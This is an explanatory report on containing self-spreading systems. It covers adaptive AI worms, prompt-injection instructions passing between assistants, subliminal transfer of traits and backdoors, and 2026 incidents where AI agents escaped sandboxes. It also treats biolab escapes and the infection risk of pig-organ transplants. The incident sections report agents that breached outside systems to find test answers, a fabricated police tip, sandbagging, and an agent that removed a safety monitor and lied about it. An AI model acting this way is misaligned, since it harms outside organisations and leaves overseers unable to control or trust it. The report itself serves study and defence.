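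The best-documented self-spreading AI malware of 2026 is also a laboratory prototype. A computer worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. Traditional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so administrators can stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks use. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses a publicly available model to work out a new approach for each machine. The researchers ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average it copied itself to 20.4 of them, and the longest chains of copies reached seven generations. Because the worm could alter its own records, the researchers also checked the machines directly.

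The worm's individual break-in attempts succeeded only 44% of the time, but other copies tried again after a failure. The worm can run its model on captured machines that have GPUs, so it does not depend on a company that could cut it off. The main runs used a shared pool of GPUs, which may have made the spread look faster than it would be. In a separate test, the worm set up a full copy, including the model, in 22 of 32 attempts. The network was also easy to attack, since every machine had at least one planted weakness and none ran active defences.

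Familiar security measures still work against such a worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists dividing networks into segments, isolating infected machines, patching flaws and cancelling stolen credentials. These all lower R by reducing the number of machines each copy can reach or enter.

The experiments measured whether models can replicate when told to, not whether they would try unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests. However, Air and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* adds a scenario in which an automated process keeps shutting down the services the agent is supposed to maintain. A model that never copies itself without such pressure might do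 so when copying helps it finish a task.

Companies now give this ability less weight in their policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic removed autonomous replication from the thresholds that trigger its ASL-3 protections when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI had already moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases. An assessor therefore can't assume that a model that has passed a company's threshold review is unable to spread.

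### People who copy weights

Someone with access to a model's weights can copy them even if the model itself could never reach them, and running the copy can be cheap. The smaller Qwen models in the Palisade experiments ran on a GPU that rents for one or two dollars an hour. The largest frontier models need far more computing power, which limits how many people could use a stolen copy but would not stop a government or a large criminal group.

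In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted them for anyone to download. R can be very high for a file that many people want, because one upload can supply thousands of downloads.

Before a model's weights are first copied, the developer can limit how many people have access, store the weights securely and cap how much data can leave the building. Afterwards it has little control. The UK AI Security Institute notes that anyone who holds the weights can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and that the developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies it does not host. The same is true of weights that a company publishes. In some Palisade runs, without any suggestion from the researchers, agents downloaded the Qwen weights from a public website instead of copying them from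 the machine they were on.

### Instructions that pass between agents

Harmful behaviour can spread among AI agents without any transfer of model weights. An agent reads a document or message containing instructions, acts on them and writes them into something that another agent later reads. This requires a channel between the agents and a recipient that accepts the instructions and passes them on.

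*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured the process in simulated offices and households, where each person had an AI assistant with its own memory. The assistants could not talk to one another, but their users exchanged files. In the largest simulations, with 30 assistants and three contaminated files at the start, each assistant infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This number, R, fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. The instructions reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those running the two most susceptible models.

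Spread was very uneven. About 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the most active fifth caused 69% of transmissions. In one run, a single file caused 22 of 30 infections and was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. An assessor who counts only infected assistants would miss such a file, which can restart the spread after a long quiet period.

Once the assistants had read the instructions, they adopted them in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. They came across a contaminated file in only 18% to 55% of readings, so low exposure limited the spread more than resistance did. The main version of the attack also required the assistants to contact an outside server, which a list of approved destinations would block. A filter on what assistants store in memory caught every infected entry from the main attack, but it also flagged 4 of 24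 harmless ones. The software in the experiment used neither protection by default.

Other experiments found more resistance. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them an idea to promote. A harmless enthusiasm for whale welfare spread more readily than a belief that AI should dominate humans, which failed to take hold in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could contact only one other, the idea usually got no further. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. The researchers judged the risk "real but currently limited".

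The two studies are compatible because an attack's success depends partly on the effort behind it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tuned its instructions to each model, and its search took much longer to succeed against GPT-5.6 Luna than against other models. A model that resists one set of instructions may still follow a better set.

An agent that rarely starts harmful work may still continue it after another agent has started it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested four model set-ups on 20 scenarios. The agents took a prohibited action in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% when they inherited unsafe work. The researchers supplied that work and measured only one handover, so the result shows that agents are susceptible, but not that an outbreak would sustain itself. Twenty scenarios are also too few to tell how often an agent would take the first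 unsafe action.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether test environments that looked separate really were. In one widely used set-up, two supposedly isolated containers could exchange data because they shared a default network. Disconnecting the receiving container from the network stopped the exchange. A developer that runs thousands of agents in parallel could connect them by accident and so create a channel for spread.

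Self-copying instructions can arise without an outside attacker. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI reported that while it was training its models against attacks, instructions emerged that copied themselves into emails, files and chat messages. OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulated tools.

### Traits that pass through training data

Developers often train one model on text written by another, and this can pass on traits that nobody can see in the text. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. For example, they told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student often came to prefer owls too, although the word "owl" appeared nowhere in the lists.

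In the original number experiments, the trait passed only when teacher and student started from the same base model. If that were always true, developers could prevent the transfer by training the student from a different base. Later work found that traits can also pass between different models, but less often and more weakly. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models that differed in known ways. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students in one family developed a stronger preference than any comparison student, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. Across two families with different designs, 14% of students did, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

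*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A trait leaves traces in the teacher's output that depend partly on the teacher's internal features, and a student with different features picks them up less reliably.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by adjusting a small add-on instead of the original weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it generally weakened or vanished when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

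In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute the LoRA explanation. They trained students on about 26,000 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. A student with the smallest LoRA add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, against 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. But full training also passed on the preference with far more data, and Tang and colleagues found the effect in a small model without LoRA. The training method therefore seems to change how strongly a trait passes to the student, and a developer cannot rely on full training to prevent it.

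*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that the process which transfers a harmless fondness for cats can also transfer a tendency to hack during agent tasks and a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off). The effect depended on the exact set-up.

These experiments each follow a single step from teacher to student, so they do not measure R. For a trait to keep spreading, developers would have to train new models on the student's output, then train more models on those models' output, and the trait would have to survive each time. Each step requires a human decision and a training run, so this kind of spread is slow. It is also hard to notice, because the trait can pass to the student even after every mention of it is deleted from the training data. The most dependable way to block it is to keep a suspect model's output out of other models' training data, which requires records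 of which model produced what. Using a different base model for the student is a useful second barrier.

### Machines made of living cells

Some machines made of living cells can copy themselves too, though only with a lot of help. A xenobot is a cluster of cells from the frog *Xenopus laevis*, less than a millimetre across, that can swim in a dish. The cells carry the standard frog genome, as *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* points out, so their unusual behaviour comes from their arrangement and surroundings.

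In 2021, Sam Kriegman and colleagues put xenobots in a dish with loose frog stem cells. The swimming xenobots pushed the cells into piles, and large enough piles developed into new swimming clusters over several days. The researchers gave these offspring fresh loose cells to repeat the process. Spherical xenobots soon stopped producing offspring, but a C-shaped design found by a computer search lasted for up to four generations. Kriegman later wrote in *Biological Robots* that making a self-replicating robot took careful planning, although it essentially meant putting the right material into the right shape.

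The parent xenobots copied the arrangement of their cells. They did not grow or divide to make offspring, and they depended entirely on the loose cells. *Mind the matter* likewise describes xenobots as replicating when they can interact with such cells. A pond has no loose frog stem cells, so an escaped xenobot's R there would be zero. An assessor could conclude this without a long trial, because the missing ingredient is known and the experimenters control it.

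Brain implants, muscle-powered robots and transplanted organs cannot reproduce. Those containing them can focus on preventing harm to the person or site, provided someone has separately checked whether the software, or any animal viruses that came with an organ, could spread.

Engineered microbes need a different assessment because they can make complete copies of themselves from ordinary nutrients. An escaped bacterium will establish itself if its descendants divide faster than they die, and many laboratory strains fail because wild microbes outcompete them. Temperature, food or a mutation can change the outcome, so a colony's failure in one soil sample is weak evidence that the strain would fail in a river. Some engineered organisms are meant to spread, such as those carrying a gene drive, which spreads a chosen gene through a wild population.

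### Why a negative test is weak evidence

As with other capability tests, a model may fail a replication test only because it lacked tools or time, refused the task, or held back. Failure supports a claim that the model would not spread only if the model was unable to replicate, and only for the version and tools that the testers used.

Refusals are the easiest to check. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 Palisade runs. Air and colleagues excluded those runs from its 33% success rate, and counting them as failures would have lowered the rate to 15%. The lower figure may describe an ordinary user's experience, but someone who has the weights can remove the refusals. The Qwen models also sometimes refused a task under one description and did it under another.

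Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out. Models can sometimes tell a test from real use, and the UK AI Security Institute confirmed that they can underperform when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. The institute also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming without being told to, but in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. The search could catch only intentions that a model wrote down, so the result is mildly reassuring about the models of 2025 and is little evidence about more capable ones.

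Tests also leave out resources available outside the test. Researchers had judged that models small enough to run on one GPU were too weak for serious self-replication, yet Guan and colleagues built their worm around one by giving it better tools and information. The worm could look up public advisories, which let it exploit flaws that became public after the model's training ended, succeeding in 41 of 67 attempts. An offline test of the model alone would not have revealed this ability.

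Too little testing can also make a system look immune. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the researchers spent 571 trial runs looking for instructions that would spread among assistants running Grok 4.6, then stopped because of the cost. GPT-5.6 Luna had looked similarly resistant at about that stage, but they found instructions that spread among its assistants after 4,002 runs. They therefore warned against treating the Grok result as evidence of immunity.

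How much a negative result lowers the estimated risk depends on how often the test catches models that can spread. For example, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can spread. If the test would catch a capable model only half the time, a negative result lowers that chance to 11%. A test that would catch 95% of capable models lowers it to about 1%. Repeating the weaker test helps only if its misses are independent. If the model detects the test every time, or the same tool is always missing, ten negative results are only slightly better evidence than one.

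### What an assessor should put in writing

Before claiming that a system would not spread, an assessor should write down answers to these questions, with the evidence for each:

- What could spread: the weights, a program built around them, a set of instructions, a trait or a living cell?
- What would each new copy need, and could it find that outside the boundary?
- Which channels lead out, including ones that nobody intended, and who has tried to send something through them?
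- What is the estimated range of R in the place where an escape would land, and does it come from early cases or from an average over a finished outbreak?
- If the claim rests on past escapes or trials that died out, how often would a system with R = 1.5 have produced the same record?
- Did the testers provide the tools, information, time and effort that a determined user could, and what did they leave out?
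- How did they separate inability from refusal, and what would they have seen if the system had recognised the test?
- Which barrier does the claim depend on most, and what would R be if that barrier failed?
- Which changes, such as a new version, a new tool or a theft of the weights, would make the answer out of date, and who will repeat the assessment when one happens?

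## When containment fails: detection, response and the odds

AI models repeatedly got out of their test environments in 2026, and their developers often found out late. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. About half reached an outside party. By the co-founder's own tally, the true number is probably over 80.

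### The 2026 escapes

The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from staff use had left its sandbox during an internal test. OpenAI had asked it to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, a task from a public competition, and to post the result only on the company's internal chat system. The competition's instructions said to submit entries on a public website, and the model followed those instead. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a way out of the sandbox. The leak did no obvious harm, but OpenAI could not undo it by quickly closing the entry, because other competitors had already seen the idea. Six later record-setting entries cited it.

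Before restoring staff access, OpenAI built a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When the company replayed a small set of earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the model's unwanted actions. OpenAI rated the missed actions as low severity, although one was an attempt, without good reason, to get into other employees' machines. When OpenAI disclosed this on 20 July, staff had had limited access again for several weeks without a serious failure.

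The next day, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. During tests of hacking ability, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model had reached the public internet. They had then broken into part of Hugging Face's production systems to look for answers to the tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account at another organisation.

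Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials before they knew whose agents were responsible. They also told law enforcement, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to discover the connection, and on 21 July the company named its own models as the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

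Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent the breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed an internal service, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, made repairs and let testing resume on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

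The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks what their systems had begun to do in the spring. The technical report suggests that some staff did see pieces of the problem, but that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how much it mattered that the agents were communicating with one another.

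OpenAI stopped the hacking tests on 20 July, but shutting down the model took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had ended all work with that family of research models and locked the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives, and on 29 July staff found and shut down one more version. OpenAI (2026) says the company brought in outside investigators, with a board committee overseeing the review. It also tightened network access and paused some training in August.

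Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error involving an outside testing partner had left a connection open. One model took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Another published a harmful software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran before the public registry removed it about an hour later.

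Anthropic halted its hacking tests on 23 July, found all three incidents the next day and notified the partner and the affected organisations on 27 July. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing. The company promised closer monitoring of test records and stricter checks on its partners' infrastructure. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description is fair for the model that stopped once it identified its target as real, but less so for Claude Opus 4.7, which identified a system as probably real and continued anyway. In September, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case.

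Meta also disclosed that models had tried to cheat on hacking tests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on the open internet, OpenAI reported. The institute had given the agents internet access without explicitly telling them how they could use it, and said this may have contributed. OpenAI models also gained unintended access to Australian government websites during training and testing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised for the company's response, according to The Geek, a Russian technology site.

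OpenAI's next escape came on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access during a search exercise that was supposed to be offline and sent questions to a public chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Staff eventually stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

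The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* reported that training resumed on 1 October under tighter security. By then OpenAI had added two independent layers of network blocking. It decided not to resume training the model that had got out, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

### How long detection and stopping took

The gaps below come from the companies' own accounts and from TechRadar. In the false police tip, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated report to police in Philadelphia.

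| Case | When it happened | Time until the developer discovered or confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini reaches three companies | May | About four months |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three cases | April | About three months |
| Anthropic model's false police tip | 18 July | 72 days |
| OpenAI agents reach the internet before the Hugging Face breach | 8 July | 11 days |
| OpenAI research model reaches a chatbot | 20 September | Within 15 minutes |

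OpenAI's monitoring improved greatly between July and September. After the Hugging Face breach, it extended automated monitoring to all its frontier reinforcement learning and evaluations, then replayed the July activity through the new system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reported. This result somewhat overstates how well the new monitors work, because OpenAI built them knowing what had happened.

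The September escape was a fairer test because nobody had planned it. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit from August applied to this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

OpenAI had written a safety case for the run, an argument backed by evidence that it was safe enough to go ahead. According to a company statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. But detection protects outsiders only if somebody acts on it, and that step went wrong.

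In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes a central system that can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system would have made little difference in September unless someone had given the order sooner. Developers also can't treat a lack of alerts as proof that nothing is wrong. The Vanguard USA reported that a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor during internal coding work and then lied about it.

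### A response procedure

On 16 October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits set by its operator, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. An agent that an outside attacker has tricked falls outside the definition. The practices and the experience of 2026 together suggest this order of response:

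1. Halt the run, along with any other run that uses the same model or shares the affected systems. The person on call needs the authority to do this before anyone understands what the agent was doing. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders correctly identified the source of the activity and still let it continue. The agencies also recommend having shutdown rules for cases where a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reported.

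2. Preserve the weights, the logs and the test environment before cleaning anything up, and keep the records where the agent cannot alter them. Investigators also need tools that will work on the day. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, but the commercial AI models it first tried refused to help because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It used an open-weight model on its own computers instead, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

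3. Find every copy of the model and everything its agents left behind. OpenAI found its last running version of the research model nine days after it had stopped the tests. On 19 July, a different model had found material left by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. Cleaning up therefore includes cancelling credentials and removing files and accounts as well as stopping the original run.

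4. Notify everyone affected, even if the investigation is incomplete. Outsiders may need to cancel credentials that the developer does not control, and they may be losing evidence. TechRadar's author points out that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, while OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia.

5. Report the incident to the authorities and, where appropriate, to the public. Some reports are a legal duty. The agencies also ask developers to share near misses voluntarily, which could help others recognise early signs such as those OpenAI saw in May and June.

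6. Decide what may restart, and treat this as a separate decision from declaring the immediate problem fixed. The agencies recommend first checking that the monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and restarting only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows why. Its repairs dealt with the weaknesses that responders had found, and the agents found another within a day. A developer should also replay the incident against the repaired system, with people trying new ways out.

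The main gap in the agencies' guidance is that it addresses developers and, to a lesser extent, organisations that deploy agents, but not organisations under attack. Hugging Face was in that last position, and it had to detect and contain the attack without knowing who was responsible. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to revise its general guidance on incidents, and participants at a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. A developer may therefore need to let software halt an agent and leave people to decide whether to lift the halt.

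### Two kinds of laboratory escape

Biologists have much more experience of containment, and they have faced the same problems. In 2003 and 2004, after the SARS epidemic had ended, researchers caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. In Singapore, a student was working with West Nile virus samples that also contained SARS virus. In Taipei, a researcher was exposed while cleaning up a spill in a maximum-containment laboratory, then flew to a conference before he fell ill. Neither man infected anyone else.

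The Beijing escape spread beyond the laboratory. Two researchers at the national virology institute fell ill. One of them, a postgraduate student, infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. The student became ill in late March 2004, but the authorities did not announce suspected SARS until 22 April. Investigators suspected that the source was a batch of virus that staff had handled with fewer precautions because they believed they had inactivated it. The first two escapes had not spread, but they were a poor guide to what would happen in Beijing.

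In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease appeared on a farm in Surrey, in southern England. The strain matched one in use a few miles away at Pirbright, where a research institute and a vaccine company shared a site. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old drains, and that vehicles had carried contaminated soil off the site. The two organisations had disagreed over who was responsible for maintaining the drains. In early September the government relaxed its restrictions, believing the outbreak was over. Within days vets found another infected farm, and the total eventually reached eight.

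At Pirbright, as at Hugging Face, the first clear sign of the escape appeared on someone else's property. Unlike a laboratory that loses a virus, an AI developer can record everything an agent does, replay the escape and, if it controls all the computers involved, stop every copy at once. The developer's disadvantage is that a virus does not search for a cracked drain the way OpenAI's agents kept searching for a weakness until they found one.

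### The dispute over the odds

Biologists have also tried to calculate how likely a disastrous escape is. Their best-known disagreement was over experiments published in 2012, in which Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and a group led from Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that a lab worker might catch such a virus and start a pandemic.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, made an estimate in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They started with US records showing four infections among laboratory staff in about 2,044 laboratory-years of work at biosafety level 3, or roughly 0.2% per laboratory per year. They put the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives

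0.2% × 5% = 0.01%, and 0.2% × 60% = 0.12%.

The annual risk of a pandemic from one laboratory was therefore about 0.01% to 0.1%, or one pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 years. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this risk by the number of people a pandemic could kill and estimated an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that a laboratory did this work.

Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that an average laboratory was the wrong comparison. None of the four infections in the US records involved a virus. His own laboratory vaccinated its staff, kept infected ferrets in sealed units, and had antiviral drugs and a quarantine plan ready for anyone exposed. He lowered the estimate to allow for these precautions, and he doubted that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread as well among people. He concluded that a pandemic would occur less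 than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of 3 million to 33 million.

Fouchier's figure is much harder to believe than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. He was right that a careful laboratory should be safer than average, and they had to assume that the altered virus could spread among people, which nobody could ethically test. But nobody had good measurements of how much each precaution reduced the risk, and multiplying the reductions together is valid only if the precautions fail independently, whereas one mistake can defeat several of them. The student in Singapore did not know that he was handling SARS virus, and a worker who does not know about an exposure has no reason to take an antiviral or enter quarantine. The SARS cases also showed that viruses do infect staff in high-containment laboratories, even though the US records contained no example.

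Any extremely low estimate also has to allow for the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's argument contains a serious flaw and that, if it does, the risk is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, 0.01% a year. The overall risk is then at least 1% × 0.01%, or one in a million per year, which is about 33,000 times Fouchier's estimate.

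### Estimating the chance of an AI escape

A developer could easily repeat Fouchier's mistake. Suppose a model has to get past three barriers, each of which fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if the other two both fail in 5% of the cases where the first does, the chance is 0.05%, or 500 times higher. The barriers might fail together because they depend on the same internal service, or because one agent passes its discoveries to others, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

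Past incidents provide a check on such calculations. Anthropic's initial review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer making 10,000 independent runs would have about a 35% chance of at least one such incident. But four of the six runs involved the same company, so they were not really independent. The true rate might be lower now that Anthropic has dealt with the configuration error, or higher because the review may have missed incidents.

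A developer would need about three million independent runs without an escape to show with 95% confidence that the escape rate was no higher than one in a million per run. It would also have to be sure that it had not missed any escapes. By then it would probably be testing a more capable model, to which the old record might not apply.

Anyone who estimates the probability of escape should say whether it is per run or per year, which models and safeguards it covers, how many incidents and near misses it is based on, and how much it would rise if the barriers failed together. A developer can measure its response more directly by staging an escape in a closed network, without warning the people on call, and timing how long they take to stop the model.

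## When the system is part of a living body

A doctor who switches off a suspect implant or removes a suspect organ may injure or kill the person who depends on it, whereas a developer that halts a suspect AI model loses time and money. The patient can also refuse the operation, leave the hospital and go to court.

Regulators therefore have much more freedom before surgery than after it. They can reject a donor pig or forbid a trial on suspicion alone, but once the organ is in a patient, they need evidence before they can restrict that patient.

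### Viruses in pig organs

Xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal cells, tissues or organs into people, is the closest real case of an augmentation that might infect others. The surgeon places the organ inside the skin and other barriers that normally keep animal microbes out, and the patient takes drugs that weaken the immune system so that it tolerates the organ. If a pig virus survived in the patient, it might adapt to people and spread to the patient's family or nurses.

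Biologists have worried most about porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs). A retrovirus writes its genes into the DNA of the cells it infects, and PERVs are already part of every pig's DNA, so a breeder cannot get rid of them by keeping the herd clean. In the 1990s, researchers found that PERVs could infect some human cells in a dish. Human blood serum normally destroys the virus, but the virus resists it after growing once in human cells, according to the CDC's *U.S. Public Health Service Guideline on Infectious Disease Issues in Xenotransplantation*. In October 1997, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped all US trials of pig tissue until their sponsors had developed sensitive tests for the virus and consent forms that explained the risk.

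The 2001 guideline cites HIV as a warning. People carried HIV for years without symptoms and passed it on, so it was well established before anyone recognised it. A pig virus that causes no early symptoms could spread the same way, and a short quarantine after surgery would not reveal it.

The evidence on PERVs is reassuring so far. In *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation*, Hawthorne, Wolf and colleagues (2026) report that no trial in animals or people has transmitted a PERV. The largest early study, by Paradis and colleagues in 1999, tested 160 people treated with living pig tissue and found no infections. That result is compatible with a true infection rate of up to about 1.9% per patient, and many of those patients had only brief contact with the tissue, whereas a whole kidney stays in place for months or years.

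A different pig virus, porcine cytomegalovirus, did reach a patient. In January 2022, surgeons at the University of Maryland gave a gene-edited pig heart to a 57-year-old man dying of heart failure. *Advancing cardiac xenotransplantation* reports that tests on the donor pig had not found the virus, but doctors detected its DNA in the patient on day 20. The heart was failing by day 49, and doctors withdrew support on day 60. The virus probably contributed to his death, although an antibody treatment may also have damaged the heart.

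The team had tested the pig with a nasal swab, although better tests had existed since 2016. *How Does a Porcine Herpesvirus, PCMV/PRV, Induce a Xenozoonosis* (2025), by the Berlin virologist Joachim Denner, criticises the swab method, partly because the virus typically inflames the noses of young pigs. By luck, the virus that the screening missed put nobody else at risk, because it does not infect human cells and multiplied only inside the pig heart.

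### What the rules and trials require

The US guideline counts a microbe as a possible risk if nobody has adequately established whether it can infect people, make them ill or spread among them. Most of the resulting precautions apply to the pigs, which breeders must raise in closed herds and test repeatedly, but patients also take on lifelong duties.

Recipients of animal organs should have regular examinations and give samples for storage, even after doctors have removed the organ, and should discuss an eventual autopsy with their families. They should not donate blood, tissue, sperm or eggs. Neither should people who repeatedly exchange body fluids with them, including sexual partners and anyone who shares their razor or toothbrush. Recipients should teach their close contacts how infections pass and ask them to report unexplained illness. The trial's sponsor should keep records linking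 each patient to the source animal for 50 years.

Current trials follow much of this. The American company United Therapeutics began EXPAND, its trial of pig kidney transplants, in 2025. NYU Langone Health's *First Gene-Edited Pig Kidney Transplant Clinical Trial Begins* says doctors will monitor recipients for animal infections for life, and the trial excludes people whose record of not following medical advice suggests they could not meet its demands. The first two transplants had to be at least 12 weeks apart, long enough to notice an infection that appears early but not one that develops slowly. DecenTrialz's copy of the trial's registry entry, *Study to Evaluate the Safety and Efficacy of the 10 GE Xenokidney*, gives the end date as October 2075.

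Local oversight is much shorter. When Northwestern University in Chicago joined the trial, its biosafety committee required biosafety level 2 and said staff who touch the kidney must join a programme that checks them for pig pathogens. Northwestern University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Review Meeting Minutes* (2025) also record that the committee's oversight will end six months after the last transplant there. After that, lifelong oversight depends on the sponsor, the transplant team and the patient.

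Different companies' pigs also pose different risks. The ten edits in the EXPAND pigs help the human body accept the kidney and limit its growth, but they don't disable PERVs. A competitor, eGenesis, breeds pigs with edits that do disable them, as Hindustan Times' *Pig kidney kept man off dialysis for 9 months* explains. Tim Andrews, who lived with an eGenesis kidney for 271 days, had no detectable pig pathogens, according to Mint's *Pig kidney keeps 66-year-old man off dialysis for 9 months*. His result is encouraging for eGenesis pigs but is little evidence about PERVs in the others. Another eGenesis recipient, Molly Falco, reached one year with the kidney in November 2026, and a 33-patient trial is due to start in January, HealthDay's *'I'm Amazed Every Day'* (2026) reported.

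A test may also find PERV genes when no human cell is infected, because pig cells can circulate in a recipient's blood. Hawthorne and colleagues want a reference laboratory to confirm any positive result before doctors isolate someone.

### Consenting for life

Research ethics and explicit US federal rules give every volunteer the right to leave a study at any time, but lifelong monitoring requires them to promise not to leave. *Xenotransplantation*, a 2022 article on the field's bioethics, doubts that anyone can meaningfully consent to a study with both conditions.

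Some ethicists would have xenograft recipients waive the right to withdraw from a trial. One version is the Ulysses contract, named after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be untied. In *Xenograft recipients and the right to withdraw from a clinical trial*, Bobier, Hurst and colleagues (2024) critically examined the case for a waiver, but acknowledged that trials which keep the right to withdraw may put the public at significant risk. In later exchanges, they and others asked whether the field is ready for trials at all if the danger is great enough to justify a waiver.

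In *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?*, Denner (2026) replies that the conflict hardly exists in practice. Anyone with a transplant needs drugs and check-ups to stay alive, so recipients will keep seeing their doctors whatever they have signed. He also rejects Ulysses contracts for transplant recipients. Psychiatrists devised these contracts for patients who expect to lose their judgement temporarily, but a recipient who later refuses a blood test may be thinking clearly.

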